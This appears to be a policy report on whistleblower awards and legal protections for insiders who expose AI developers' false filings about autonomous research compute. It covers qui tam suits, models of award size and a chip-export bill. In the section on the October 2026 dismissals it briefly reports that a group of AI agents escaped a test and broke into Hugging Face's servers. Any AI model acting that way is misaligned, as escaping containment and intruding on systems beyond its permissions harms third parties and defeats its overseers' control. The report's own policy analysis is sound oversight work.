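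Leder-Luis uses a simple model to explain why relators may bring too few suits or too many. Relators and their lawyers compare their own costs with their share of the expected recovery. They have no financial reason to consider the fraud that a suit would deter elsewhere, so they may pass up a suit that would save the public a lot of money. They also don't pay the government's costs, so they may bring a suit that isn't worth its total expense. The first problem would be worse for AI filings. A false filing might lead a regulator to miss dangerous research, but that harm has no obvious dollar value that could be used to calculate a relator's share.

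### When a false automation figure is a false claim

The developer in the earlier example reports 38 percent of its research compute as autonomous when the true share is 61 percent. If it sends that figure to an AI regulator and no federal payment depends on it, the False Claims Act does not apply, even if the developer lied deliberately. Deceiving the regulator in this way does not take any money from the government.

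A federal contract could bring a developer's self-reports under the False Claims Act. Suppose the Defense Department pays a developer $200 million for an AI system, and the contract requires the developer to keep autonomous research below 40 percent of its research compute and to report the share accurately. If the developer knows the true share is 61 percent, each invoice it sends could be a false claim. The Justice Department already brings similar cases against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. In fiscal 2025 it announced nine such settlements, totaling $52 million.

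Few AI researchers would find the awards in those cases large. The largest settlement, according to Morgan Lewis, was $11.2 million. A relator would get $1.7 million to $2.8 million of that if the government joined the suit, not much more than the OpenAI equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk.

A relator in the Defense Department example would also have to show that the false figure mattered to the decision to pay. If officials had learned the true share and kept paying, the developer could argue that it did not matter to them. The two sides would then dispute how much the government lost. The AI system might work exactly as promised, and the court would have to decide how much the missing human oversight was worth.

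A suit would be harder still to win if the false figure went to one agency and influenced a purchase by another. Jackson made this kind of argument about the vaccine. An AI relator would have to prove that the developer lied to the regulator, that the regulator would otherwise have acted differently, and that the purchasing agency would then not have bought the system. The Fifth Circuit's ruling is of little help to such a relator because it was based on the government's right to end the suit.

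The Act also covers money that a company owes the government. If Congress charged developers a fee based on autonomous compute, a developer that understated its share would underpay, as an importer does when it disguises its goods. In the earlier example, the false filing hid 2.3 million autonomous chip-hours a quarter. At a fee of 10 cents per chip-hour, the developer would underpay by $920,000 a year. Treble damages would be about $2.8 million, and the relator's share at most about $830,000, before any penalties. Larger clusters or a higher fee would increase the award, but Congress would be setting a fee mainly to create a right to sue.

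A simpler option would be to require truthful reporting in federal AI contracts, which would not need a new right to sue. Each contract could state that payment depends on the accuracy of the developer's automation filings, making it much easier to prove that a false figure mattered. But the requirement would reach only developers that sell to the government, and a developer with much to hide could give up the contracts.

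### The constitutional challenge

If Congress created a new right to sue over AI filings, the courts might strike it down. Article II of the US Constitution gives executive power to the president. Opponents of qui tam suits argue that Congress therefore cannot let private people enforce the law on the government's behalf.

In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, in Florida, accepted one version of this argument in *Zafirov*, a suit over Medicare billing. She held that relators act as officers of the United States, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how officers are chosen, applies to them. Miller Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* describes the decision as the first to find the provisions unconstitutional.

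The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, overturned that decision on 1 September 2026. It held that an officer must have a continuing position, while a relator's role lasts only as long as one case. The court also considered that relators receive at most a single payment and that nobody else can take over their role (Cleary Gottlieb, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026).

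The court sent two other objections back to the trial court without ruling on them. One is that qui tam suits take away power the Vesting Clause gives the president. The other is that they interfere with the president's duty under the Take Care Clause to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

Every appeals court that has ruled on the constitutionality of qui tam suits has upheld them, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. In 2023 Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett wrote that there were substantial arguments against the suits. In May 2026 the Court declined to hear a case that could have raised the issue, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Janssen has challenged the constitutionality of qui tam suits in its appeal, but the Third Circuit sent that case to mediation after hearing arguments in March.

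A ruling may come sooner from the Fifth Circuit, where a medical practice has raised the same objections in *Taylor*. Two of that court's judges have questioned its 2001 decision upholding qui tam suits. The Justice Department has joined *Taylor* to defend such suits. The Jackson ruling may help the department's case, because Willett wrote that "the claims remain the Government's to control". The more control the government keeps over a suit, the harder it is to argue that the relator has taken over the president's job.

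If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the Justice Department could still sue companies itself. Agency award programs should also survive, because in those programs the whistleblower only supplies information and officials bring the case.

### Private suit or agency award

The best reason to allow private suits over AI filings is that a regulator might not act on tips. Its officials would deal with the same few developers every quarter and might come to depend on their cooperation. A president who wanted faster AI development could also tell the regulator to go easy on developers. Even if the regulator did nothing, a whistleblower with conclusive logs could sue and present the logs to a judge.

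This protects insiders from a regulator that is slow or understaffed. It does much less against a government determined to protect a developer, as Jackson's case shows. The Justice Department must give the relator a chance to be heard before a court dismisses the suit, but it can argue that the suit conflicts with federal policy.

Private suits also have drawbacks that tips do not. An engineer could send a regulator the relevant log in an afternoon, while a contested suit can take more than a decade. If the government declines to join, the court normally unseals the complaint. Because fraud complaints have to be specific, one about a false compute share would probably reveal how much compute the developer had and what its agents did with it. ARI's blueprint would keep most of that information confidential. A judge could keep parts of the record sealed, but the opposing lawyers and their experts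 would still need access to those parts.

Lawyers and economists disagree about whether qui tam suits or agency tip programs better filter out weak claims. Casey and Niblett use a model in *Noise Reduction* to argue that qui tam suits can improve the quality of whistleblowers' information. A relator has to find a lawyer who will take the case, whereas anyone can send an agency a tip. In fiscal 2025, tips to the SEC outnumbered new qui tam suits by more than ten to one, even excluding tips from the two most prolific senders.

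A weak False Claims Act suit can cost a company years of legal fees, whereas an agency can discard a weak tip at no cost to the company. An agency with technical staff could also check a figure against a log much faster than a court could. Many tips about AI filings would each concern a single number, so a regulator is probably better placed than a court to screen them.

Business groups object that qui tam suits undermine companies' own systems for catching mistakes. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit relators to 10 percent of the recovery if they sued without first using the company's internal reporting system. The institute also complains that relators can sue over facts the company has already disclosed to the government. Both complaints matter for automation filings because honest errors will be common and the regulator wants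 companies to correct them quickly. But an internal report can warn executives who falsified a figure, so the 10 percent limit should not apply to insiders who have good reason to suspect their managers.

An agency award should therefore be the main route, with a private suit as a backup. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) similarly suggests that qui tam suits could exist alongside SEC-style awards for violations of chip export rules. For AI filings, the insider would first have to give the evidence to the regulator. If the regulator had neither opened an examination nor given written reasons for refusing within, say, 180 days, the insider could sue under seal.

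Congress would have to set a fixed penalty for a false filing, since there would often be no government loss to triple. It should preserve the Justice Department's power to end a suit, which would strengthen the law against a constitutional challenge. But it should require the department to report each time it uses that power to the congressional committees that oversee the regulator. The statute should also state that the agency awards remain in force if a court strikes down the right to sue.

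## Setting the size of the award

If awards are too small, a regulator may receive no reports. An engineer at an AI developer may hold millions of dollars in shares and expect years of high pay. The award has to be large enough to make reporting a reasonable choice for that engineer, but not so large that it tempts anyone to stage a violation or let one get worse.

### The insider's calculation

An insider can weigh reporting in much the same way as the developer weighs lying. Besides the sanction, F, the calculation needs five new symbols:

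- a is the insider's share of the sanction;
- p is the probability that an insider who reports eventually collects the award;
- d is the value today of a dollar that arrives when the award does;
- M is the moral value of reporting to the insider, expressed in dollars;
- L is what the insider expects to lose by reporting.

Reporting is worthwhile when

aFpd + M > L.

The probability p is lower than s, the chance that the regulator proves the violation after a tip, because the regulator may prove the violation but then refuse the award or fail to collect the money.

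Suppose first that the insider cares only about money, so M is zero, and is certain to lose $2 million, roughly the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. If the sanction is $1 million and the award is 30 percent, the award would pay $300,000, and a 10 percent chance of receiving it is worth $30,000. With the same percentages, the sanction would have to be about $67 million for the expected award to cover the loss. If the money takes four years to arrive and a dollar a year from now is worth 95 cents today, the sanction would have to be about $82 million.

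Few insiders would be certain to lose everything, and Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. Beri and Baker studied 30 cases and found that reporting damaged the whistleblower's career in 43 to 57 percent of them, made little or no difference in 23 to 40 percent, and helped in 17 to 30 percent. They give ranges because some outcomes are unknown. An insider might therefore put the chance of serious harm at about half.

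Other insiders have much more to lose than Kokotajlo did. The $100 million signing bonuses that Sam Altman said Meta had offered were for a few sought-after people, but they suggest how widely employees' potential losses could vary within one company. The table uses invented losses and assumes a 30 percent award and a four-year wait.

| What the insider could lose | Expected loss (L) | Sanction needed if p is 10% | Sanction needed if p is 50% |
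|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million in equity, for certain | $2 million | $82 million | $16 million |
| $2 million in equity and three years' pay at $1.5 million, with 50% probability | $3.25 million | $133 million | $27 million |
| $50 million in equity, with 50% probability | $25 million | $1.0 billion | $205 million |

The insider's chance of collecting matters more than the share of the sanction offered. Raising the share from 20 to 30 percent cuts the necessary sanction by a third, while raising the chance of collecting from 10 to 50 percent cuts it by four-fifths. A regulator with clear definitions and staff who can read a scheduler log may therefore attract more insiders than one that offers a larger share but loses most of its cases.

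Faster payment matters most to people who need the money. If an employee values a dollar paid next year at 95 cents today, cutting the wait from four years to one lowers the necessary sanction by only 14 percent. But an engineer who has lost a salary might value that dollar at 80 cents, and then the same change lowers the necessary sanction by almost half. Grunewald doubts that insiders would risk their careers for an award that might arrive only after a decade of uncertainty.

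### Current penalties are too small to share

California's SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If both states awarded insiders 30 percent of the penalty, an insider could receive at most $300,000 for a violation in California or a first violation in New York, and $900,000 for a later violation in New York. Even a guaranteed, immediate award of that size would not replace $2 million in equity.

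If New York treated four false quarterly summaries as four violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 million and the maximum award $3 million. If the insider had a 50 percent chance of collecting that award after four years, it would be worth about $1.2 million when they decided whether to report.

A state that also copied the SEC's threshold could not pay an award for a single first violation, because even the maximum penalty would not exceed $1 million.

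Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the 10 to 30 percent that the SEC pays, unless sanctions are high enough to provide the extra incentive. A larger percentage cannot solve the problem while penalties are this low, because even the entire $1 million would be less than the insider's loss. It is also unnecessary if penalties are large enough to deter a developer. In the earlier example, deterring a lie that 30 people knew about took a sanction of $880 million. If an insider has a 50 percent chance of collecting 10 percent of that after four years, the award is worth $36 million to them, which would compensate even the person who expects to lose $25 million.

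Lawmakers should therefore raise penalties before raising the whistleblower's share of them. They could follow US export law, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC may face a $1 billion fine over chips it made for Huawei. A 30 percent award from a fine that size would be $300 million.

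A filing law could set the maximum sanction at twice the cost of the computing power that the developer misreported. The developer in the earlier example hid 2.3 million autonomous chip-hours in a quarter. If a chip-hour costs $2, the hidden computing cost $4.6 million and the maximum would be $9.2 million. A developer with 100 times as much computing power that reported the same false percentage would face a maximum of $920 million. The maximum grows with the company, but the formula would need a minimum to deter smaller developers.

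Beri and Baker warn that introducing very high sanctions and awards all at once could make AI companies more hostile to later rules, and companies might cite a generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits. They suggest that in some circumstances a government should start with a programme that covers only a few laws and extend it gradually. A regulator could begin with false reports of compute shares and headcounts, which are the easiest to prove.

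### Why people report

So far M has been zero, but most known whistleblowers seem to have cared about more than money. Beri and Baker drew cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, relying mainly on interviews and press reports. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, 33 percent a grudge and 27 percent a financial motive, and many had more than one. Money could have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

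This sample does not show that awards matter little. Only four of the 30 people reported through a legal procedure that could have paid them. The sample also contains only people who came forward, so it favours those whose moral value, M, was high enough to outweigh their loss without an award, and it leaves out the people an award is supposed to persuade.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample of 30 is small and drawn from successful and famous cases. They also had to infer motives from published accounts, and whistleblowers have an interest in appearing selfless. To limit this bias, Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts and left a field blank when they were unsure.

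If insiders have moral motives, an award can work without covering their whole loss. Suppose 30 insiders each expect to lose $2 million by reporting, and the moral value they place on reporting is spread evenly between zero and $2 million. Without an award, nobody reports. If the award has an expected value of $500,000, the quarter of insiders who value reporting at more than $1.5 million will report. With a 30 percent share, even odds of receiving the award and a four-year wait, an award of that expected value requires a sanction of only $4.1 million.

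Even a $1 million sanction would lead about two of the 30 in this example to report, and one good tip may be enough. But assuming an even spread is generous. Many of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had discovered fraud or safety violations with obvious victims, while a false percentage in a confidential filing may look like a paperwork offence. If no insider put the moral value above $1 million, nobody would report unless the expected award exceeded $1 million. However, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had said publicly that automated AI development worried them, and some might feel strongly about a lie that concealed it.

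Two economic models are relevant to the size of the award. In Yehonatan Givati's 2016 model, as Beri and Baker summarise it, the best award rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain (G in this report) and the informant's personal loss (L). A larger G means that the regulator needs a higher chance of a tip to deter the lie, and a larger L means that it must pay more to reach any given chance. Beri and Baker argue that both are unusually high in AI, because breaking a rule could give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and researchers who report it may give up lucrative careers in a small industry where many people know each other.

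Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur showed in 2009 that the best policy depends on why people report. An engineer who wants a clear conscience may report even if nothing comes of it. One who wants to stop dangerous research will report only if the regulator is likely to act, so extra money might be better spent on investigators than on awards. Someone with a grudge may report a trivial error as readily as a serious lie, which makes checking tips more important. A regulator will not know the mix of motives in advance, but it could ask everyone who sends a tip what nearly stopped them, and adjust the programme after a few years.

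### Whether money weakens conscience

An award could also reduce M, an effect economists call crowding out. An engineer who would have reported out of duty may feel that taking money makes the act look greedy, or fear that colleagues will see it that way. If an award with an expected value of $122,000 lowered each insider's moral value by $200,000, fewer people would report than with no award.

Experiments do not settle how common crowding out is. Wallmeier's 2023 review found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but Beri and Baker describe its experimental evidence on crowding out as conflicting. They conclude that the benefits of awards seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

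In a laboratory experiment by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020), participants could report a fraud that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the influence of other people's expected approval or disapproval. The prospect of being judged increased reporting when the public understood the harm and decreased it when the public did not. That could be a problem for AI filings, because few people outside the field know why a false compute share might matter.

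In a survey experiment with more than 2,000 US employees, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) found that offering money could be unnecessary, or even make people less willing to report, when the misconduct provoked a strong ethical reaction. When it did not, the size of the reward was often decisive. A false automation figure probably wouldn't provoke a strong ethical reaction in most employees, which argues for offering awards and making them large.

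Neither experiment closely resembles an engineer's real decision about whether to report, because laboratory participants risk only small sums and survey respondents risk nothing. False Claims Act suits increased when expected payments rose, which is better evidence because the people who filed them had careers at stake.

The greatest danger is an award large enough to make reporting seem mercenary but too small to cover much of the whistleblower's loss. A state unwilling to raise its $1 million cap might do better to offer only protection from retaliation, with no award. Where awards are large, the regulator could let insiders decline the money or send it to a charity, so that those who don't want to be paid can still report.

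### Share, bounty or replacement

The regulator could set the award as a percentage of the sanction, pay a fixed bounty, guarantee a minimum or replace the equity that the insider lost. The table shows what an insider who lost $2 million in equity would receive after a successful case.

| Form of award | Sanction of $1 million | Sanction of $50 million | Sanction of $880 million |
|---|---|---|---|
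| 20% of the sanction | $200,000 | $10 million | $176 million |
| Fixed bounty of $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 20%, with a guaranteed minimum of $5 million | $5 million | $10 million | $176 million |
| Replacement of lost equity | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

A fixed bounty is easy to advertise, and an engineer can understand it without guessing the size of the sanction. But it pays the same for a trivial lie as for one that hides dangerous research. A bounty larger than the sanction, such as $5 million when the sanction is only $1 million, would also invite collusion. A guaranteed minimum award carries the same risk unless the law sets a minimum sanction well above it.

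An award that only replaces lost equity would persuade few insiders to report. If the regulator pays only after proving a violation, and the chance of that is 50 percent, an insider who stands to lose $2 million would get back only $1 million on average. The award would have to be $4 million for the average payout to match the loss, even before allowing for delay. If the regulator instead paid every insider who lost equity, whether or not it proved a violation, it would attract weak tips from people who were about to lose their jobs anyway. Replacing equity also pays an executive far more than a junior engineer for handing over the same log, and officials would have to value shares that may not trade on any market.

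Giving the insider a share of the sanction, and setting a minimum sanction, avoids most of these problems. If a proven lie costs the developer at least $50 million and the insider's share is at least 10 percent, anyone who qualifies receives at least $5 million if the developer pays. A 50 percent chance of receiving $5 million in four years is worth just over $2 million today, enough to cover Kokotajlo's equity. A developer that spends more than $100 million a year on training could probably afford a $50 million sanction.

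The $50 million minimum penalty may also make officials hesitate to punish a small lie. If they call it an honest mistake instead, the insider gets nothing. The law could include a lesser offence, such as careless reporting, with a smaller penalty and a smaller award.

A maximum award would answer the objection that $176 million is an absurd sum for one engineer. A cap of $50 million, for example, might barely reduce willingness to report, since most people who would refuse $50 million would also refuse $176 million. But a cap also reduces what the developer would have to pay insiders to keep quiet. If 30 insiders could each claim $50 million, the total would be $1.5 billion, which is more than the $880 million sanction. With five insiders it would be only $250 million. The regulator could apply a cap when many people had access to the record and lift it when very few did.

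### The chip bill as a drafting model

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the bill on export-control awards that the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026, already contains much of the text that an award programme needs. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the House version, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, but Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page lists no vote by the full House.

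In June Representative Tom Kean proposed a revised text for the annual defence bill (Kean 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In July an article in Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that three other chip bills were likely to join the Senate's version, but did not list this one.

The two texts differ in ways that would matter to an insider:

| Provision | Senate text | Kean's text |
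|---|---|---|
| Duty to pay | The agency "may" pay | The agency "shall" pay |
| Smallest fine that qualifies | None | More than $1 million |
| Total award | 10 to 30% of the fine collected | 10 to 30% of the fine collected |
| Several people in one joint report | Equal shares | Shares at the agency's discretion |
| Violations before the law takes effect | Not mentioned | Covered, if the report comes afterwards |
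| Money the fund keeps at year end | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

A programme for AI filings should require that the agency "shall" pay, as in Kean, and set no threshold, as in the U.S. Senate text. An agency that only "may" pay can refuse an insider who met every condition, which lowers p for the next one. A threshold isn't needed to spare officials from processing small claims, because a minimum sanction would already do that.

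Equal shares are predictable, but they can discourage people from combining their evidence. Suppose a cluster engineer working alone has a 30 percent chance of winning a $20 million award, an expected value of $6 million before any discount. If a policy officer who has seen the filing joins, the chance rises to 80 percent and each person's expected share is $8 million. If a third person joins without improving the odds, each expected share falls to $5.3 million, less than the engineer would expect alone. The law could let people who report together agree on their shares in advance.

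Both texts would make the agency decide within 60 days whether a tip is credible and, if it is, open an investigation. The U.S. Senate text would also require the agency to update the whistleblower within 90 days and at least every 90 days after that, although it could leave out sensitive details. These deadlines would help an AI insider who has reported and cannot tell whether anyone is looking into the tip. They would not limit how long the investigation may take.

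An award programme also needs a standing fund. The bill would create one and credit it with fines from cases that depended on whistleblowers. When an award is a share of money already collected, that money can cover it. A fund is essential when the developer cannot pay, or when the regulator restricts the developer's research instead of imposing a fine. Under the Senate text, awards come only from fines, so an insider whose tip led to some other penalty would receive nothing. An AI law should let the regulator pay the minimum award from the fund in such cases.

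IAPS expects that BIS's regular income from penalties would let a whistleblower programme grow within one or two years. Those penalties had a median of $29 million a year from fiscal 2011 onwards, although the Senate text would credit the fund only with fines that came from tips. A new AI regulator would have no such income, so Congress would have to provide the initial funding. With only a handful of developers to regulate, it might collect a fine only once every several years. Kean's approach of holding a permanent balance would suit such irregular income better than returning most of the money to the Treasury every year.

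The fund should not pay for the regulator's general work. IAPS warns that an agency that can spend fines on enforcement has a reason to seek unjust fines. The Senate text permits such spending once the agency has paid all outstanding awards. That incentive could be very strong for an AI regulator, since a single $880 million sanction would be more than ten times the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

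### Who should be eligible

Some of the best witnesses will have helped produce the false filing. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in the wrongdoing. An analyst whose manager told them to move pre-training into the research total can describe the instruction and supply the email, which is better proof of a knowing lie than the log alone. Excluding every participant from awards would therefore protect the executives who gave the order.

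The law should exclude anyone who proposed or ordered a false statement in a filing, or who signed the filing knowing that it was false. Otherwise, an executive could order a false figure, collect a bonus for it and then claim an award for reporting it. The law could pay people who followed instructions a reduced share of the sanction, such as 10 percent, and less if they profited from the lie. Even a reduced share would be a large sum if the sanction was large.

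Compliance staff are supposed to correct errors, and a company will find it harder to fix mistakes if those staff can earn more by reporting them externally. The U.S. Senate text therefore generally bars awards for information that people obtained through compliance or audit roles. It still allows an award if the person reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm or that the company was obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they told a supervisor or a senior compliance officer.

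For AI filings, a 120-day wait is too long. The developer would submit another quarterly filing before the wait ended, and the people who compile the filing may be the only ones who see both the true figure and the reported one. Thirty days would give the company time to correct an honest error. The exception for financial harm would also need rewriting, because a false automation figure may endanger the public without costing anyone money.

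The bar covers information that someone obtained as "an employee of an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits" for the violator. A developer that runs its own internal audits might argue that it is such an entity and that the bar therefore applies to its whole staff. An AI law should base the bar on the person's own duties.

The Senate text also bars awards for information that someone obtained by committing a crime, but it applies the same exceptions to this bar. Under a literal reading, an engineer who broke into a colleague's account could qualify for an award by telling a supervisor and waiting 120 days. IAPS suggests limiting the exceptions to compliance and audit staff. An AI law should do so, and it should also make clear that an engineer does not commit a crime by sending the regulator a log they were allowed to read.

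Both versions of the bill allow foreign nationals to claim awards, except for people on certain US sanctions and export blacklists. IAPS explains that most export violations occur abroad, and that the SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries. In AI, the more common case would be a foreign researcher working in California, who may lose the right to stay in the US along with the job. L should include that loss, though money may not make up for it. Beri and Baker suggest giving international whistleblowers S visas, a US visa category for informants.

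### Waiting for the violation to grow

If every false filing adds to the sanction, an insider may earn more by waiting for the developer to lie again. Suppose each false quarterly filing adds $100 million to the sanction, and the award is 20 percent of the total. An engineer could receive $20 million for reporting after one filing and $40 million for reporting after two. But an engineer who waits risks a colleague reporting first and taking the award.

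If an engineer is one of five insiders, each with a 2 percent chance of reporting in any quarter, there is a 92 percent chance that the other four all stay silent that quarter. Together, the risk that someone else reports first and the delay reduce the value of an award of a given size by about 9 percent for each quarter the engineer waits. An engineer who cared only about money would wait until the developer had submitted 11 false filings, about two and a half years after the first. With 30 insiders, someone else is much more likely to report first, so the engineer would wait for only one filing after the first.

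A larger percentage does not give employees a reason to delay reporting, since it raises the awards for reporting now and reporting later in the same proportion. It can even lead them to report sooner. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $10 million by reporting, has even odds of collecting an award and would wait four years for the money. After one false filing, a 20 percent award is worth $8.1 million, adjusted for the odds and the delay, so the engineer would lose money by reporting before the developer lies again. A 30 percent award is worth $12.2 million, so reporting immediately pays.

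To avoid rewarding delay, the award should stop growing soon after the insider learns of the lie. The regulator could calculate it from the false filings submitted up to 60 days after the insider first had convincing evidence, even if the developer's sanction covers later ones. An engineer who discovered an old lie and reported it promptly would still receive a share of the whole sanction, but waiting more than 60 days would not increase the award. The regulator would have to establish when the insider knew, but access records for the log would often show that. It should also allow extra time for people who were trying to get the figure corrected inside the company.

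A rarer risk is that someone will cause a violation in order to report it. Grunewald points out that an employee could profit by leading an employer to break the rules, because the employer would pay the fine, but says there are no known examples in other successful programmes. An engineer who secretly altered a log so that the developer filed a false figure would have trouble collecting an award, because the developer would not have known the figure was false. The U.S. Senate text also requires whistleblowers who want an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury.

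## Protecting the person who reports and the secrets they carry

An award has to outweigh what an insider expects to lose by reporting, and that loss depends heavily on how likely the developer is to identify them. Suppose an engineer would lose $10 million in equity and future pay if identified, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of identification is 20 percent, the expected loss is $2 million. If the award is 30 percent of the sanction, and the engineer has a 50 percent chance of collecting it after four years, the sanction must be about $16 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance of identification is 90 percent, the sanction must be about $74 million.

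Employers often retaliate against whistleblowers, as they did against 57 to 67 percent of those Beri and Baker studied. A developer that learns of a tip about a false filing has few suspects for who sent it. If only five people could have seen both the compute log and the filing, a record of who opened the log last month may narrow the list to one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused, like Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists published the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been in the documents. The company released former employees from the promise.

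In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to open an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate public disclosure if other channels failed.

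OpenAI replied that its staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Platformer pointed out that the signatories alleged recklessness but gave few details. The agreements they were protesting may be part of the reason. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.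 Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI's search for a leak reportedly began with a September article about Astra, a new model whose design improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the company suspected three safety researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI's security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company found that they had set messages in those chats to disappear.

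OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. On the day it dismissed the three researchers, it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Eight days later it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

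The researchers dispute this. In a four-page letter of 8 October they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it.
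- Balesni said that the company had lost trust in him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The letter adds that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for talking to METR. The public evidence cannot settle the matter, since both people who leak design secrets and people who simply want privacy use disappearing messages.

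Twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October about the dismissal of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

The case of these three shows how a developer can search for a source. An engineer who had tipped off a regulator about a compute share might face the same questions about phones and outside contacts. None of the three has publicly claimed to have reported to a regulator, though, so their case is weak evidence of how whistleblower law would work.

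Retaliation can be hard to prove. A company can nearly always point to some information rule the whistleblower has broken, and sometimes the breach will be the real reason for the dismissal. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak of what he said was a harmless brainstorming document. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

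### Whom the law protects

Current whistleblower protections differ in whom they cover and what those people may report. None of the laws or bills in the table provides for an award.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, and violations of SB 53 | In force |
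| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in general | Violations of any law or regulation | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended by the EU AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a violation through work | Violations of the AI Act | In force for AI since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff of AI companies | Violations of federal law on AI, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Senate bill |

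An engineer who runs a computing cluster would probably fall outside SB 53's whistleblower provisions, because managing safety risks is not part of the job. Section 1102.5 would cover the engineer, but it has an exception that lets employers act against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. A developer could argue that its scheduler logs are trade secrets. A law on automation filings should state that the exception does not apply to confidential tips to the regulator.

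California makes retaliation easier for employees to prove. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 protects, the courts presume retaliation unless the employer gives a legitimate reason. The 90 days would end before the developer's next quarterly filing, so a developer could delay the punishment until the presumption no longer applied.

The EU's rules cover more kinds of people than California's, and they require an employer that dismisses a whistleblower to prove it had a reason other than the report. But the rules are applied by courts in EU member states, so they would probably do little for a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco.

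The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let staff who suffer retaliation complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. The National Whistleblower Center lists reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages as the remedies. An engineer who earned $1.5 million a year and spent two years out of work could therefore recover $6 million in back pay. An employer could not use an employment contract or compulsory arbitration to remove these rights.

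Protection for equity is less certain. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might treat cancelling shares as retaliation under the bill, or might call the shares' value speculative. They would add a sentence naming the loss of equity as retaliation. That sentence should also cover exclusion from share sales. Shares in a private developer are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, and the company can decide who takes part, so it could otherwise leave an engineer with $2 million in shares that she can't sell.

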